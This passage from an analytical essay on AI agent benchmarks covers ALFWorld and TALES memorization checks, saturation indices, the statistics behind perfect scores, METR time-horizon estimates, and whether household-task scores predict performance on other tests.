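| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 55.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

Before training, the new names changed each model's score by no more than 3.5 points, so they didn't make the games much harder. After training, the same models scored 14 to 24 points lower with the new names, because they had come to depend on the original ones.

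Gu and colleagues conclude that training teaches both the meaning of commands and a shortcut based on their names, and that trained models often stay ahead of untrained ones when the commands are renamed. On ALFWorld with the new names, however, only the smallest model scored higher after training, by 1.5 points, and the two Qwen models scored 12.5 and 7 points lower.

These models may still have learned something useful about household tasks. Gu and colleagues found that trained agents sometimes kept typing the old names, which would hide any such knowledge. A tester could check by letting the parser accept both the old and new names. If the scores recovered, that would mean the agents had learned the tasks but were still using the old names.

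A renaming test without a control is much harder to interpret. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) replaced 32 object names with synonyms in the feedback from EB-ALFRED, a related household benchmark. A ReAct agent's score fell from 55.3 to 30.0. But the parser still used the original names, so the agent had to work out which old name matched each new one. This extra task could also have lowered the score, so the drop doesn't measure how much the agent had memorized.

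**Equal training.** Testers can also give every model the same practice before comparing them. Gu and colleagues did this with their four models. With the original command names, Gemma 3 12B was 23.5 points behind Qwen3-8B before training and 5 points behind afterward. The gap may have narrowed because Qwen3-8B had already had more practice with similar tasks, or because both models were approaching the limit of what the recorded runs could teach. Qwen3-8B's early lead didn't come from memorized command names, because it did just as well with new ones.

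The training method can also greatly change the size of one model's lead over another. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Llama 3.1 8B beat the smaller Llama 3.2 3B by 5.6 points after GRPO training and by 25.9 points after training with PPO, an older method. In each comparison, the two models had the same amount of data.

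## Reading scores near the ceiling

Even small models complete more than 90% of ALFWorld's games after training on them, and several of the strongest models complete every ALFWorld game in TALES without such training. When scores are this high, a better model can score almost no higher. The scores may mean that models have mastered the task, or that the test's cases aren't difficult enough to show the limits of their ability.

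### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest score the benchmark allows. A benchmark that meets only the first condition is stagnant.

Stagnation may be temporary. The models may share a weakness that a later method removes, or noise may hide real differences between them. Faulty tasks can also keep scores close together, as happened with τ-bench's original airline tasks.

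The definition leaves out human performance because models can outscore people on a test and still differ measurably from one another, and because many benchmarks have no reliable human score.

The second condition is hard to check because few benchmarks have a known maximum. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the highest score any model has reached. Top models that score close to one another must also score close to the best of them, so the condition is met almost automatically. Their numerical index therefore measures how tightly the top scores cluster, and they acknowledge that it can be high even when every score is low.

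### How the saturation index works

The index compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. It starts from the standard error of each score:

SE(*s*) ≈ √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*ᵅ)

Here *n* is the number of test items. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for the error in a percentage. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 by default, which replaces the number of items with its square root. The benchmarks they study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and under the ordinary formula the largest would have errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

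The next step divides the gap between the two scores by the standard error of that gap:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²)

The index is then:

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call S very low below 0.01, low below 0.3, moderate below 0.7, high below 0.9, and very high above that.

Take a hypothetical ALFWorld leaderboard on the standard 134 games, where the best model scores 98% and the fifth best 95%. That is a difference of about four games. With the default α, the formula treats the 134 games as if there were only 11.6:

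R = 0.03 / √((0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 11.6) ≈ 0.39

S = exp(−0.39²) ≈ 0.86

| α | Games the formula counts | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 0.39 | 0.86 | high |
| 1 | 134 | 1.34 | 0.17 | low |

The same five models on the same games can get a label of "very high", "high" or "low", depending on α, a setting that has no correct value. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of their benchmarks kept the same label. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for ranking many benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

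The labels also don't match the usual significance test. In the last row of the table, R is below 1.96, so the difference between the two models isn't significant at 95% confidence, yet the label is "low". A difference becomes significant only when S falls to about 0.02.

For a single benchmark, it's better to compare two models game by game. Only games that one model completed and the other failed help to separate them. In the best case for the 98% model, it completed everything the 95% model did and four more games. If the models were equally good, the same model would win all four of those games 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴), which is too often to rule out luck. The leader would need to win at least six such games and lose none. A single run of the 134 games therefore can't separate a model that completes all of them from one that completes 129 (96.3%).

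### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They drew candidates from 61 model reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, and dropped any with unclear scoring or outdated leaderboards. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60, including 14 at 0.9 or above. These counts use the default α and would change with another value.

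They then looked for properties that might explain the differences.

| Property | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | up to two years old, or over five | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated; trend not significant |
| Secrecy of test data | 4 private, 56 public | no detectable difference |
| Citations, allowing for age | more or fewer | not significant (p = 0.12) |
| Use in developers' reports | more or less often | not significant (p = 0.73) |
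| Question templates | 14 with, 46 without | not significant (p = 0.10) |
| Answer format | 28 fixed-choice, 31 open-ended | no meaningful difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Documented faults | 40 with, 20 without | those with faults more saturated, but 21 months older on average |

Age and test size had the most consistent effects when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the properties together. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Developers have had more time to raise scores on older benchmarks, and the tasks have had longer to enter training data, but the study can't show which of these mattered.

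The effect of size is partly built into the formula. The same two scores, 98% and 95%, give an index of 0.86 on a test with 134 items and 0.26 on one with 10,000. Larger tests do separate close scores better, so the advice to make tests larger is sound, but it follows from elementary statistics and the 60 benchmarks add little evidence for it.

The result on private tests is even weaker. Akhtar and colleagues say they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but four private benchmarks are too few to test it. If chance alone decided which 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, none of the four private ones would be among them about 6% of the time. So even if no private benchmark had been saturated, the result would have just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study shows that private benchmarks can saturate, but it doesn't settle whether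 keeping a benchmark private helps.

The paper's abstract also says that expert curation makes a benchmark more resistant to saturation. The analysis supports this only tentatively. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups differed significantly in age.

### Scores in the five TALES environments

The five sets of text games in TALES have saturated to different degrees. The table gives the range of scores among the ten best models at 100 steps, and the Jericho row adds GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which played only those games. The last two columns apply the saturation index to the five highest of these scores in each set. Their values are approximate because most of the scores are averages of five runs and many games award partial credit.

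| Environment | Games | Range of scores | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 98.7% to 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 81.9% to 100% | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 88.3% to 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 90.2% to 96.3% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Jericho | 54 | 14.5% to 24.9% | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Eight of the ten models scored 100% on ALFWorld. The other two, o3 at medium effort and GPT-5.1, scored 88.3% and 91.7%. On ScienceWorld, the best and worst of the ten differed by the equivalent of less than two games.

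With the default α, the index is almost as high for Jericho as for ScienceWorld, although no model reached 25% on Jericho. The top models score close together on both, but they are near the ceiling only on ScienceWorld. Cui and colleagues can tell the two cases apart because their walkthroughs reach 58.2% on Jericho within 100 steps, so the models have plenty of room to improve. The step limit isn't the only obstacle, since seven of the Jericho games take no more than 50 steps to complete and even the best models don't complete them consistently.

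The walkthroughs score 100% in the other four environments, so the last few points on ScienceWorld are achievable. Someone could check whether the models share a weakness by reading the transcripts of runs that miss those points.

The overall TALES score hides most of this. A model that scored 100% on the 68 easier games and 0% on Jericho would get 55.7, and the ten best models score between 58.2 and 64.2. About half of that six-point spread comes from Jericho. As models approach the ceiling on the easier games, differences in the overall score increasingly come from Jericho, so it's better to read each environment's score separately.

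### What a perfect score proves

A model that completes every game in a test may still fail on the next one. The number of games limits how low its true failure rate must be. If a model fails a fraction *f* of all games of this kind, its chance of completing *n* games in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result doesn't exclude at 95% confidence:

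*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Games completed without a failure | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 12 (ALFWorld in TALES) | 22% |
| 30 (ScienceWorld in TALES) | 9.5% |
| 134 (standard ALFWorld test) | 2.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An agent with a perfect score on the 12 ALFWorld games in TALES could therefore still fail more than one game in five on a longer test. The standard test is much more informative, but a failure rate of 2.2% would still matter in use, because an agent doing 50 chores a day would fail about once a day.

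Replaying the same games provides less evidence about a model's failure rate than playing new ones. Seven of the eight models with perfect ALFWorld scores in TALES completed all 12 games in five separate runs, and the eighth, Claude Fable 5, had only one run. Success on 60 different games would exclude a failure rate above 4.9%. But each of the seven models had its 60 successes on only 12 games, which is good evidence that it can repeat its success on those games and much weaker evidence about other games.

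Luck also affects who gets a perfect score. A model with a true success rate of 99% would complete all 134 games in about a quarter of its runs. The first model reported to "solve" ALFWorld might have had a lucky run without being better than other models.

These limits account only for chance, so they are valid only if the scoring is correct and the test games are a fair sample of the games that matter. A model with a perfect score on 134 games from six task types could still fail at any rate on a seventh type.

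### A ceiling that widens the error range

Some benchmarks approach their ceiling without any model scoring near 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's software skills by its "time horizon", the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

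To estimate it, METR hires professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula for this curve:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

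The numbers *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each model. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). To locate that point precisely, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the model usually fails. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the suite, many different curves fit the results almost equally well, so the error range grows as the estimate rises.

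In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives some of the estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, with their confidence intervals.

| Model | Horizon with 170 tasks, in minutes | Horizon with 228 tasks, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
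| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

With the old suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, compared with 1.8 times for o3. With the new tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

That improvement didn't last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that she didn't take the number literally. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements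 above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report, that model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

Choices in the analysis also matter more when scores are close to the ceiling. METR found a mistake in its regularization, a setting that stops the fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting the mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

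*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how far an estimate can depend on tasks that nobody has run. Astra had to answer without writing out its reasoning. It reached the ceiling on ten of the shorter benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where its success rate would fall. The first estimate of its time horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

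The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler accounted for this uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated time for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend across models is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

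The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the earlier suite.

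Models still have a lot of room to improve on some of the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Scores on tasks like these won't reach a ceiling soon, but grading the work takes expert judgment, which is slower and harder to reproduce than an automatic check.

### Mastery, or a test that is too easy

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neither good nor bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid and the top models score near its ceiling, they have probably mastered the task, as its designers hoped. But a test that is too easy, too small or too narrow produces the same scores.

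Running a very simple program on a test can help show whether the test is too easy. On ALFWorld, Chen and Chen's search script completed all 134 unseen games without using a language model. A perfect score therefore shows that an agent can reliably carry out six kinds of chore in these simulated rooms, but not that it plans well, because the script gets the same score without planning.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because of the revision, but it is unlikely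 to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

No simple script could do well on those problems, and the strongest models of 2025 failed almost all of them. Reaching the ceiling on them is strong evidence that models have become much better at very hard mathematics. But the scorer needs a stored answer, so the benchmark includes only problems that someone had already solved. It doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or work on one that may have no neat solution. Epoch AI also runs a benchmark of open problems, where nobody knows the answers in advance.

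ScienceWorld falls between these cases. The best agent averaged 17% in 2022, while the top models in TALES score 90% to 96%, and no search script explains the rise. The benchmark includes matched conductivity tasks, one version with named materials and one with unknown materials. Scores are now high enough that comparing the two can show whether a model is relying on remembered facts.

TALES includes only 30 ScienceWorld games, too few for that comparison. The full ScienceWorld benchmark has about 7,200 variations, so a tester could run the comparison on hundreds of matched tasks. When a benchmark's average score no longer separates models, comparing two groups of its tasks can still show how the models succeed.

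### Options for a saturated benchmark

Adding tasks of the same difficulty can help separate models that score near the ceiling, but the number of runs needed soon becomes very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 98% and 95%, a tester would need about 590 separate games for each model. For 99.5% and 99%, the tester would need about 4,700. Harder tasks separate strong models with far fewer runs because they move the models' scores back toward the middle of the scale.

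Adding harder tasks also changes what the benchmark measures. When METR enlarged its suite, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR could make this comparison because it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the old suite. It skipped the others for several reasons, including that some were no longer available. Anyone who adds tasks should keep the old ones, rerun several models on both versions, and give the new version its own version number.

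Akhtar and colleagues also recommend regularly replacing some tasks or rotating hidden ones. This is sensible protection against memorized answers, though their data don't show that hidden tasks slow saturation.

A tester can keep the same tasks and measure something other than the average success rate. GPT-5.1 scored 91.7% on the 12 ALFWorld games in TALES, which is 55 successes in 60 attempts, with five runs per game. It may have failed one game in all five runs or failed five different games once each. A user could avoid the first kind of failure by not giving the model that type of task, but the second could happen on any task. Publishing the results for each game would show which kind occurred.

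Measuring very high reliability takes many tasks. METR doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. On a test with 134 games, two broken games would keep a perfect agent below 99%.

Resource use is easier to measure. If two agents both complete every game, the tester can compare how many commands they used, how much text they generated and what the run cost. A lower step limit would also spread the scores out again, but it would reward agents for finding objects quickly, which depends partly on luck and on knowing where people keep things. The scores would then support a claim about efficient searching rather than planning.

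A benchmark that the best models have saturated can still measure weaker ones. Qwen2.5-7B completed 18.7% of the ALFWorld games before it trained on them, so small models still have plenty of room to improve. A saturated benchmark can also serve as a minimum check. If a leading model completes only 60% of games that other leading models always complete, something is wrong, and the cause may be the harness. Cui and colleagues expect Jericho to become a minimum check one day, as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K already have. The tester should set the pass mark for such a check in advance and not rank the models that pass.

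It makes sense to retire a benchmark when it can no longer separate the models people want to compare and its remaining failures come mostly from faulty tasks. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to set the criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark when they create it. For example, a designer could decide to stop publishing rankings once the top five models no longer differ significantly in a game-by-game comparison. Without such a rule, developers can keep advertising gains of a point or two that are within the margin of error.

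## Testing whether the score predicts performance elsewhere

Suppose one model completes more ALFWorld games than another, and the prompt, the parser, the scoring and memorized solutions don't explain the difference. If the score measures planning, the higher-scoring model should also do better on other tasks that require planning. If its advantage disappears outside ALFWorld, the score supports only a claim about ALFWorld.

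### Choosing the outside measure

A tester should name the outside measure and the expected result before looking at any scores, much as Freiesleben recommends for designing a benchmark. With dozens of benchmarks to choose from, some will agree with ALFWorld by luck, and the tester can easily think of a reason afterward why those were the relevant ones.

The tester also needs a comparison test that doesn't depend on the target capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) gives the example that scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a history or geography quiz. Otherwise, the scores are evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but not of a separate mathematical ability.

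To test the claim that ALFWorld measures planning, a tester could compare agents' ALFWorld scores with their scores on two other tests. One would ask agents to put actions in order in another household simulator, and the other would be a quiz on household facts. If ALFWorld measures planning, its scores should correlate more strongly with the ordering test than with the quiz.

A benchmark can predict performance elsewhere only if its scores vary, so ALFWorld can't predict differences between models that all score 100% on it. Random error also weakens correlations. If half the variation in each test's scores is noise, two tests of the same ability will correlate at only about 0.5.

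If a paper claims that a model will succeed just as often elsewhere, the model's success rate should be the same on the outside measure. A claim that one model plans better than another requires only that the two models rank in the same order, even if both score much lower there.

### From text to the simulator in 2020

The ALFWorld paper reports a measure of performance outside the text games. Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent, BUTLER, on text, then tested it in both the text games and the visual simulator, with no further training between the two tests.

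| Test | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text games | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator, with perfect perception and movement | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator, with camera images | 19% | 10% |
| Simulator, with camera images and goals that people wrote | 8% | 3% |

In new rooms, the success rate fell from 35% in text to 10% in the simulator. The researchers then gave one version of the agent a correct list of the objects in view and let it jump straight to each place. This recovered 16 of the 25 percentage points lost, so most of the loss came from seeing and moving rather than from choosing the wrong actions. The simulator still differed from the text world in other ways, such as its limits on which objects fit in a container.

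The loss is probably a little smaller than the table shows. Shridhar and colleagues trained each agent eight times and kept the version that scored highest on the text test, which favors the text scores.

The text scores also poorly predicted which chores an agent could do in the simulator. Agents trained only on cooling tasks completed 91% of them in text when tested in new rooms, the best result for any chore, but 19% in the simulator. Agents trained on simple pick-and-place tasks completed only 50% in text but 24% in the simulator. Perfect perception raised the simulator completion rate to 60% for heating tasks but only to 27% for cooling tasks, although the two chores follow the same plan in text.

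The paper has less evidence on whether agents that do better in text also do better in the simulator. It compares BUTLER with an identical network that learned only from recorded demonstrations. In new rooms, BUTLER completed 37% of the text games in a separate set of runs, compared with 9% for the other network. In the simulator, the figures were 10% and 5%. BUTLER scored higher in both settings, but two agents are too few to establish a correlation.

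### Limiting what the agent can reach

An ALFWorld agent can go to any piece of furniture in the room with one command. *ProcWorld* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with and without this ability. Its simulated homes have up to ten rooms, and its tasks come in text and visual versions. In the easiest setting, the agent can jump to any object, as in ALFWorld. In the harder settings, it can reach only places within 3 or 1.5 meters with one command, and it has to explore the rest of the home.

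The researchers ran 12 open language models using five prompting methods on 3,600 tasks, with a limit of 50 commands. The table gives their averages for the strongest models in text.

| Reach | Success rate | Average number of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 81% | 18.5 |
| 3 meters | 38% | 36.8 |
| 1.5 meters | 19% | 43.4 |

The step limit probably isn't the main cause of the drop. Assuming every failed run used all 50 commands, the successful runs at 1.5 meters took about 16 on average, so few can have come close to the limit. A map that let agents return directly to places they had visited also helped little, raising the average for all 12 models at 1.5 meters from 6.1% to 6.7%.

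The limits also changed some models' rankings. Among models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 was clearly best with unlimited reach, but Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 matched or beat it with limited reach. Llama also overtook Qwen2.5 among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 is better at planning and Llama at spatial reasoning. These small models rarely succeeded with limited reach, but 3,600 tasks are enough to detect small differences. Someone using an ALFWorld-style score would have picked the wrong model for a home the agent had to explore.

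Wang and colleagues report that the text and visual versions rank language models similarly. However, software used perfect object labels to turn the visual scene into text for that comparison, so the comparison doesn't test whether models understand images. A related model that did work from images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, completed 21.7% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% for a text model of the same size that received the labels. Working from images didn't lower the score for this pair, whereas limiting the reach lowered the strongest text models' scores by 62 points.

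Neither version is close to operating a real robot. The agents choose high-level actions and have a 360-degree view, and the rendered images are easier to interpret than images of a real home. The largest models tested had 72 billion parameters and are now well behind the leading models, so the success rates are out of date. The experiment would be worth repeating with models that score near 100% on ALFWorld, because their scores might differ again when their reach is limited.

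Two household benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. *LOTA-BENCH* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models plan chores in two simulators. On instructions from ALFRED, the source of ALFWorld's tasks, GPT-4 scored 40% and GPT-3 21%. On chores such as putting away groceries in VirtualHome, the other simulator, GPT-4 scored 34% and GPT-3 41%.

The reversal is hard to interpret because the VirtualHome score gives partial credit, GPT-4 needed a different setup since OpenAI offered it only through a chat interface, and a 7-point difference on 100 tasks could be chance. Still, anyone who had seen only the ALFRED result would have expected GPT-4 to have a large lead on both benchmarks.

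### Splitting household success into parts

Household benchmarks may disagree because they combine several abilities in different proportions. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) tested four of these abilities separately. In each test, the model did one part of the work, and existing data or software supplied the rest.

| Ability | What the model must produce | Example of a mistake |
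|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | the exact end state that an instruction asks for | including an open freezer in the goal of drinking water |
| Subgoal decomposition | a series of intermediate states | opening a box that is already open |
| Action sequencing | a list of actions that reaches the goal | taking something from a closed box |
| Transition modeling | the conditions and effects of each action | not requiring the agent to hold the toothbrush before brushing |

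ALFWorld mainly tests action sequencing and searching. Its goals come from templates, so they need little interpretation. In the *Embodied Agent Interface* tests, the model is given a description of the starting state and has little to search for. Because of these differences, a model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 338 instructions in VirtualHome and 100 longer tasks in a simulator called BEHAVIOR. The overall average hid large differences in specific skills. In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both averaged 65.7%. But when the models defined the conditions and effects of actions, a planning program found a working plan for 80.5% of the tasks with Claude's definitions and 91.9% with Gemini's. In BEHAVIOR, o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at action sequencing (56% to 47%) but lower at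 subgoal decomposition (31% to 49%).

The tests also show why plans failed. In BEHAVIOR, 36% of GPT-4o's action plans left out a necessary step, while 9% had steps in the wrong order. For o1-preview, the figures were 6% and 0%. A success rate alone would show that o1-preview was better, but not that its advantage came mostly from leaving out fewer necessary steps, such as opening a container.

Choi and colleagues found a similar mixture of causes when they sorted GPT-3's failures on the ALFRED tasks. 28% came from errors in planning the actions and 31% from choosing the wrong object. Another 12% came from ambiguous or incorrect instructions, so those failures are not evidence about the model.

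Error types can also help explain why models rank differently in different simulators. On action sequencing in BEHAVIOR, o1-preview scored 81% and Mistral Large 33%. In VirtualHome, o1-preview scored 65% and Mistral Large 78%. But 11.5% of o1-preview's VirtualHome plans named objects or actions that didn't exist, and software couldn't parse another 6.6%. Neither problem occurred in its BEHAVIOR plans, so at least part of the reversal came from invalid names and formatting errors.

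Li and colleagues measured each ability in both simulators, so their scores can also show whether action sequencing and subgoal decomposition behave like separate abilities. The table gives rank correlations across the 18 models, calculated from the published success rates.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Action sequencing in both simulators | 0.75 |
| Subgoal decomposition in both simulators | 0.87 |
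| Both abilities in VirtualHome | 0.82 |
| Both abilities in BEHAVIOR | 0.85 |
| Action sequencing in VirtualHome, subgoals in BEHAVIOR | 0.65 |
| Action sequencing in BEHAVIOR, subgoals in VirtualHome | 0.84 |

The two simulators' action sequencing scores agree no more closely with each other than with the subgoal decomposition scores. They would agree more closely if action sequencing were a distinct ability that both simulators measured well. Subgoal decomposition does slightly better on the same comparison, but even scores for different abilities in different simulators correlate at 0.65 and 0.84. With only 18 models, the differences between these correlations are uncertain. The simplest explanation for the strong correlations is that some models were better at nearly everything.

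### Links inside TALES

TALES raises the same problem, because scores on its command-repeating game, Simon Says, correlate at 0.79 with the score for the whole suite. The suite score includes the Simon Says games, but this overlap explains little of the correlation. Even if Simon Says scores were unrelated to scores on the other games and varied twice as widely between models, the overlap alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.16.

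The correlation supports using Simon Says as an entrance test, but it doesn't show that the game measures planning or exploration. If a planning benchmark also correlated at 0.79 with TALES, the correlation alone wouldn't show that the benchmark measures planning, because Simon Says has the same correlation and requires no planning.

The correlation also covers a very wide range of models, from ones with less than a billion parameters to some of the strongest of 2026. Correlations can be much weaker among models of similar strength. Among the ten best models in the main TALES ranking, the rank correlation between ScienceWorld and Jericho scores is only 0.22. Their ScienceWorld scores all lie within about six points of one another, so much of their order on ScienceWorld may be noise. Even so, someone choosing between them would learn little about their Jericho scores from their ScienceWorld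 scores.

Cui and colleagues also found that behavior in the easier games correlates with how much a model gains in Jericho from a limit of 300 steps. Late exploration was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.93, followed by how often an agent stalled and then made progress again, at 0.92.

These figures come from only seven models, so a correlation of 0.93 means that the two rankings differ by two swaps between neighbors. Unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about once in 300 times. That would be good evidence for a single prediction made in advance, but Cui and colleagues report the strongest of several predictors, which makes a chance match this close more likely.

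The seven models also came from only two companies, four from OpenAI (including three sizes of GPT-5.4) and three from Anthropic. Larger models may both explore for longer and gain more from extra steps, without one causing the other. Testing the prediction on new models would help, but it requires results from the easier games, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have none.

### The objection from general improvement

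The main objection to all this evidence is that newer and larger models tend to do better on nearly all benchmarks, from household chores to mathematics and history questions. Almost any two benchmarks will therefore correlate across models of different dates and sizes, even if they test no particular ability in common.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ALFWorld and another planning test each correlate at 0.9 with a model's general quality and have no other connection. They will still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If their observed correlation is 0.85, the part left after removing general quality, called the partial correlation, is small:

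(0.85 − 0.81) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 0.21

Kearns tried to remove the effect of model size, one source of general improvement. The data cover 4,395 open models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning problems. None of the question sets involves an agent. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64.

Kearns fitted a curve that predicts each score from the model's number of parameters, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The residual shows whether a model did better or worse than its size would suggest. The average correlation between residuals was 0.48, so size explained some of the shared improvement but left much of it unexplained. Factors other than size, such as the quality of the training data, also make a model better overall, so even the residuals can rise together because of general ability.

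Kearns then estimated the capabilities behind the scores. The method treats each score as a weighted mixture of a few unobserved capabilities, plus an error specific to that test. Each capability depends partly on model size:

adjusted score on a test = Σ (weight × capability) + error

capability = *w* × log(model size) + remainder

The adjustment allows for lucky guesses and for the way scores level off near 0% and 100%. The error term accounts for features a test may have that are unrelated to the capability, such as confusing wording or unusual formatting. Without that term, the method would have to treat the effects of those features as part of what the models can do.

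Ordinary factor analysis, which doesn't use model size, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. With Kearns's method, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They roughly matched simple counting and parsing, judgments about meaning such as recognizing sarcasm, and reasoning over several steps. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had mostly reflected model size.

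The results don't fully support that explanation. Another version adjusted the scores in the same way but left out model size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So adjusting the scores, rather than including model size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method without an error term and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over the earlier method wasn't statistically significant, and one question set, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of it.

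Many of the models may be closely related, in which case they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Kearns describes an earlier study of the same leaderboard that removed redundant models and kept only 591 of 3,862, whereas Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results. The method is still a useful starting point for agent benchmarks, but it needs many models tested under the same conditions. It also needs the models' sizes, which developers rarely publish for their leading models.

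### Getting around general improvement

One answer to the objection is to compare models from the same generation. This removes much of the improvement over time, but it leaves fewer models with more similar scores. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance is an unlikely explanation. In the tests by Li and colleagues, action sequencing scores in the two simulators correlate at 0.75 across all 18 models but at about zero among the nine that scored highest in VirtualHome. This shows that the 0.75 came mostly from the difference between strong and weak models. It doesn't prove that the simulators measure different things, because narrowing the range of scores weakens even a real correlation.

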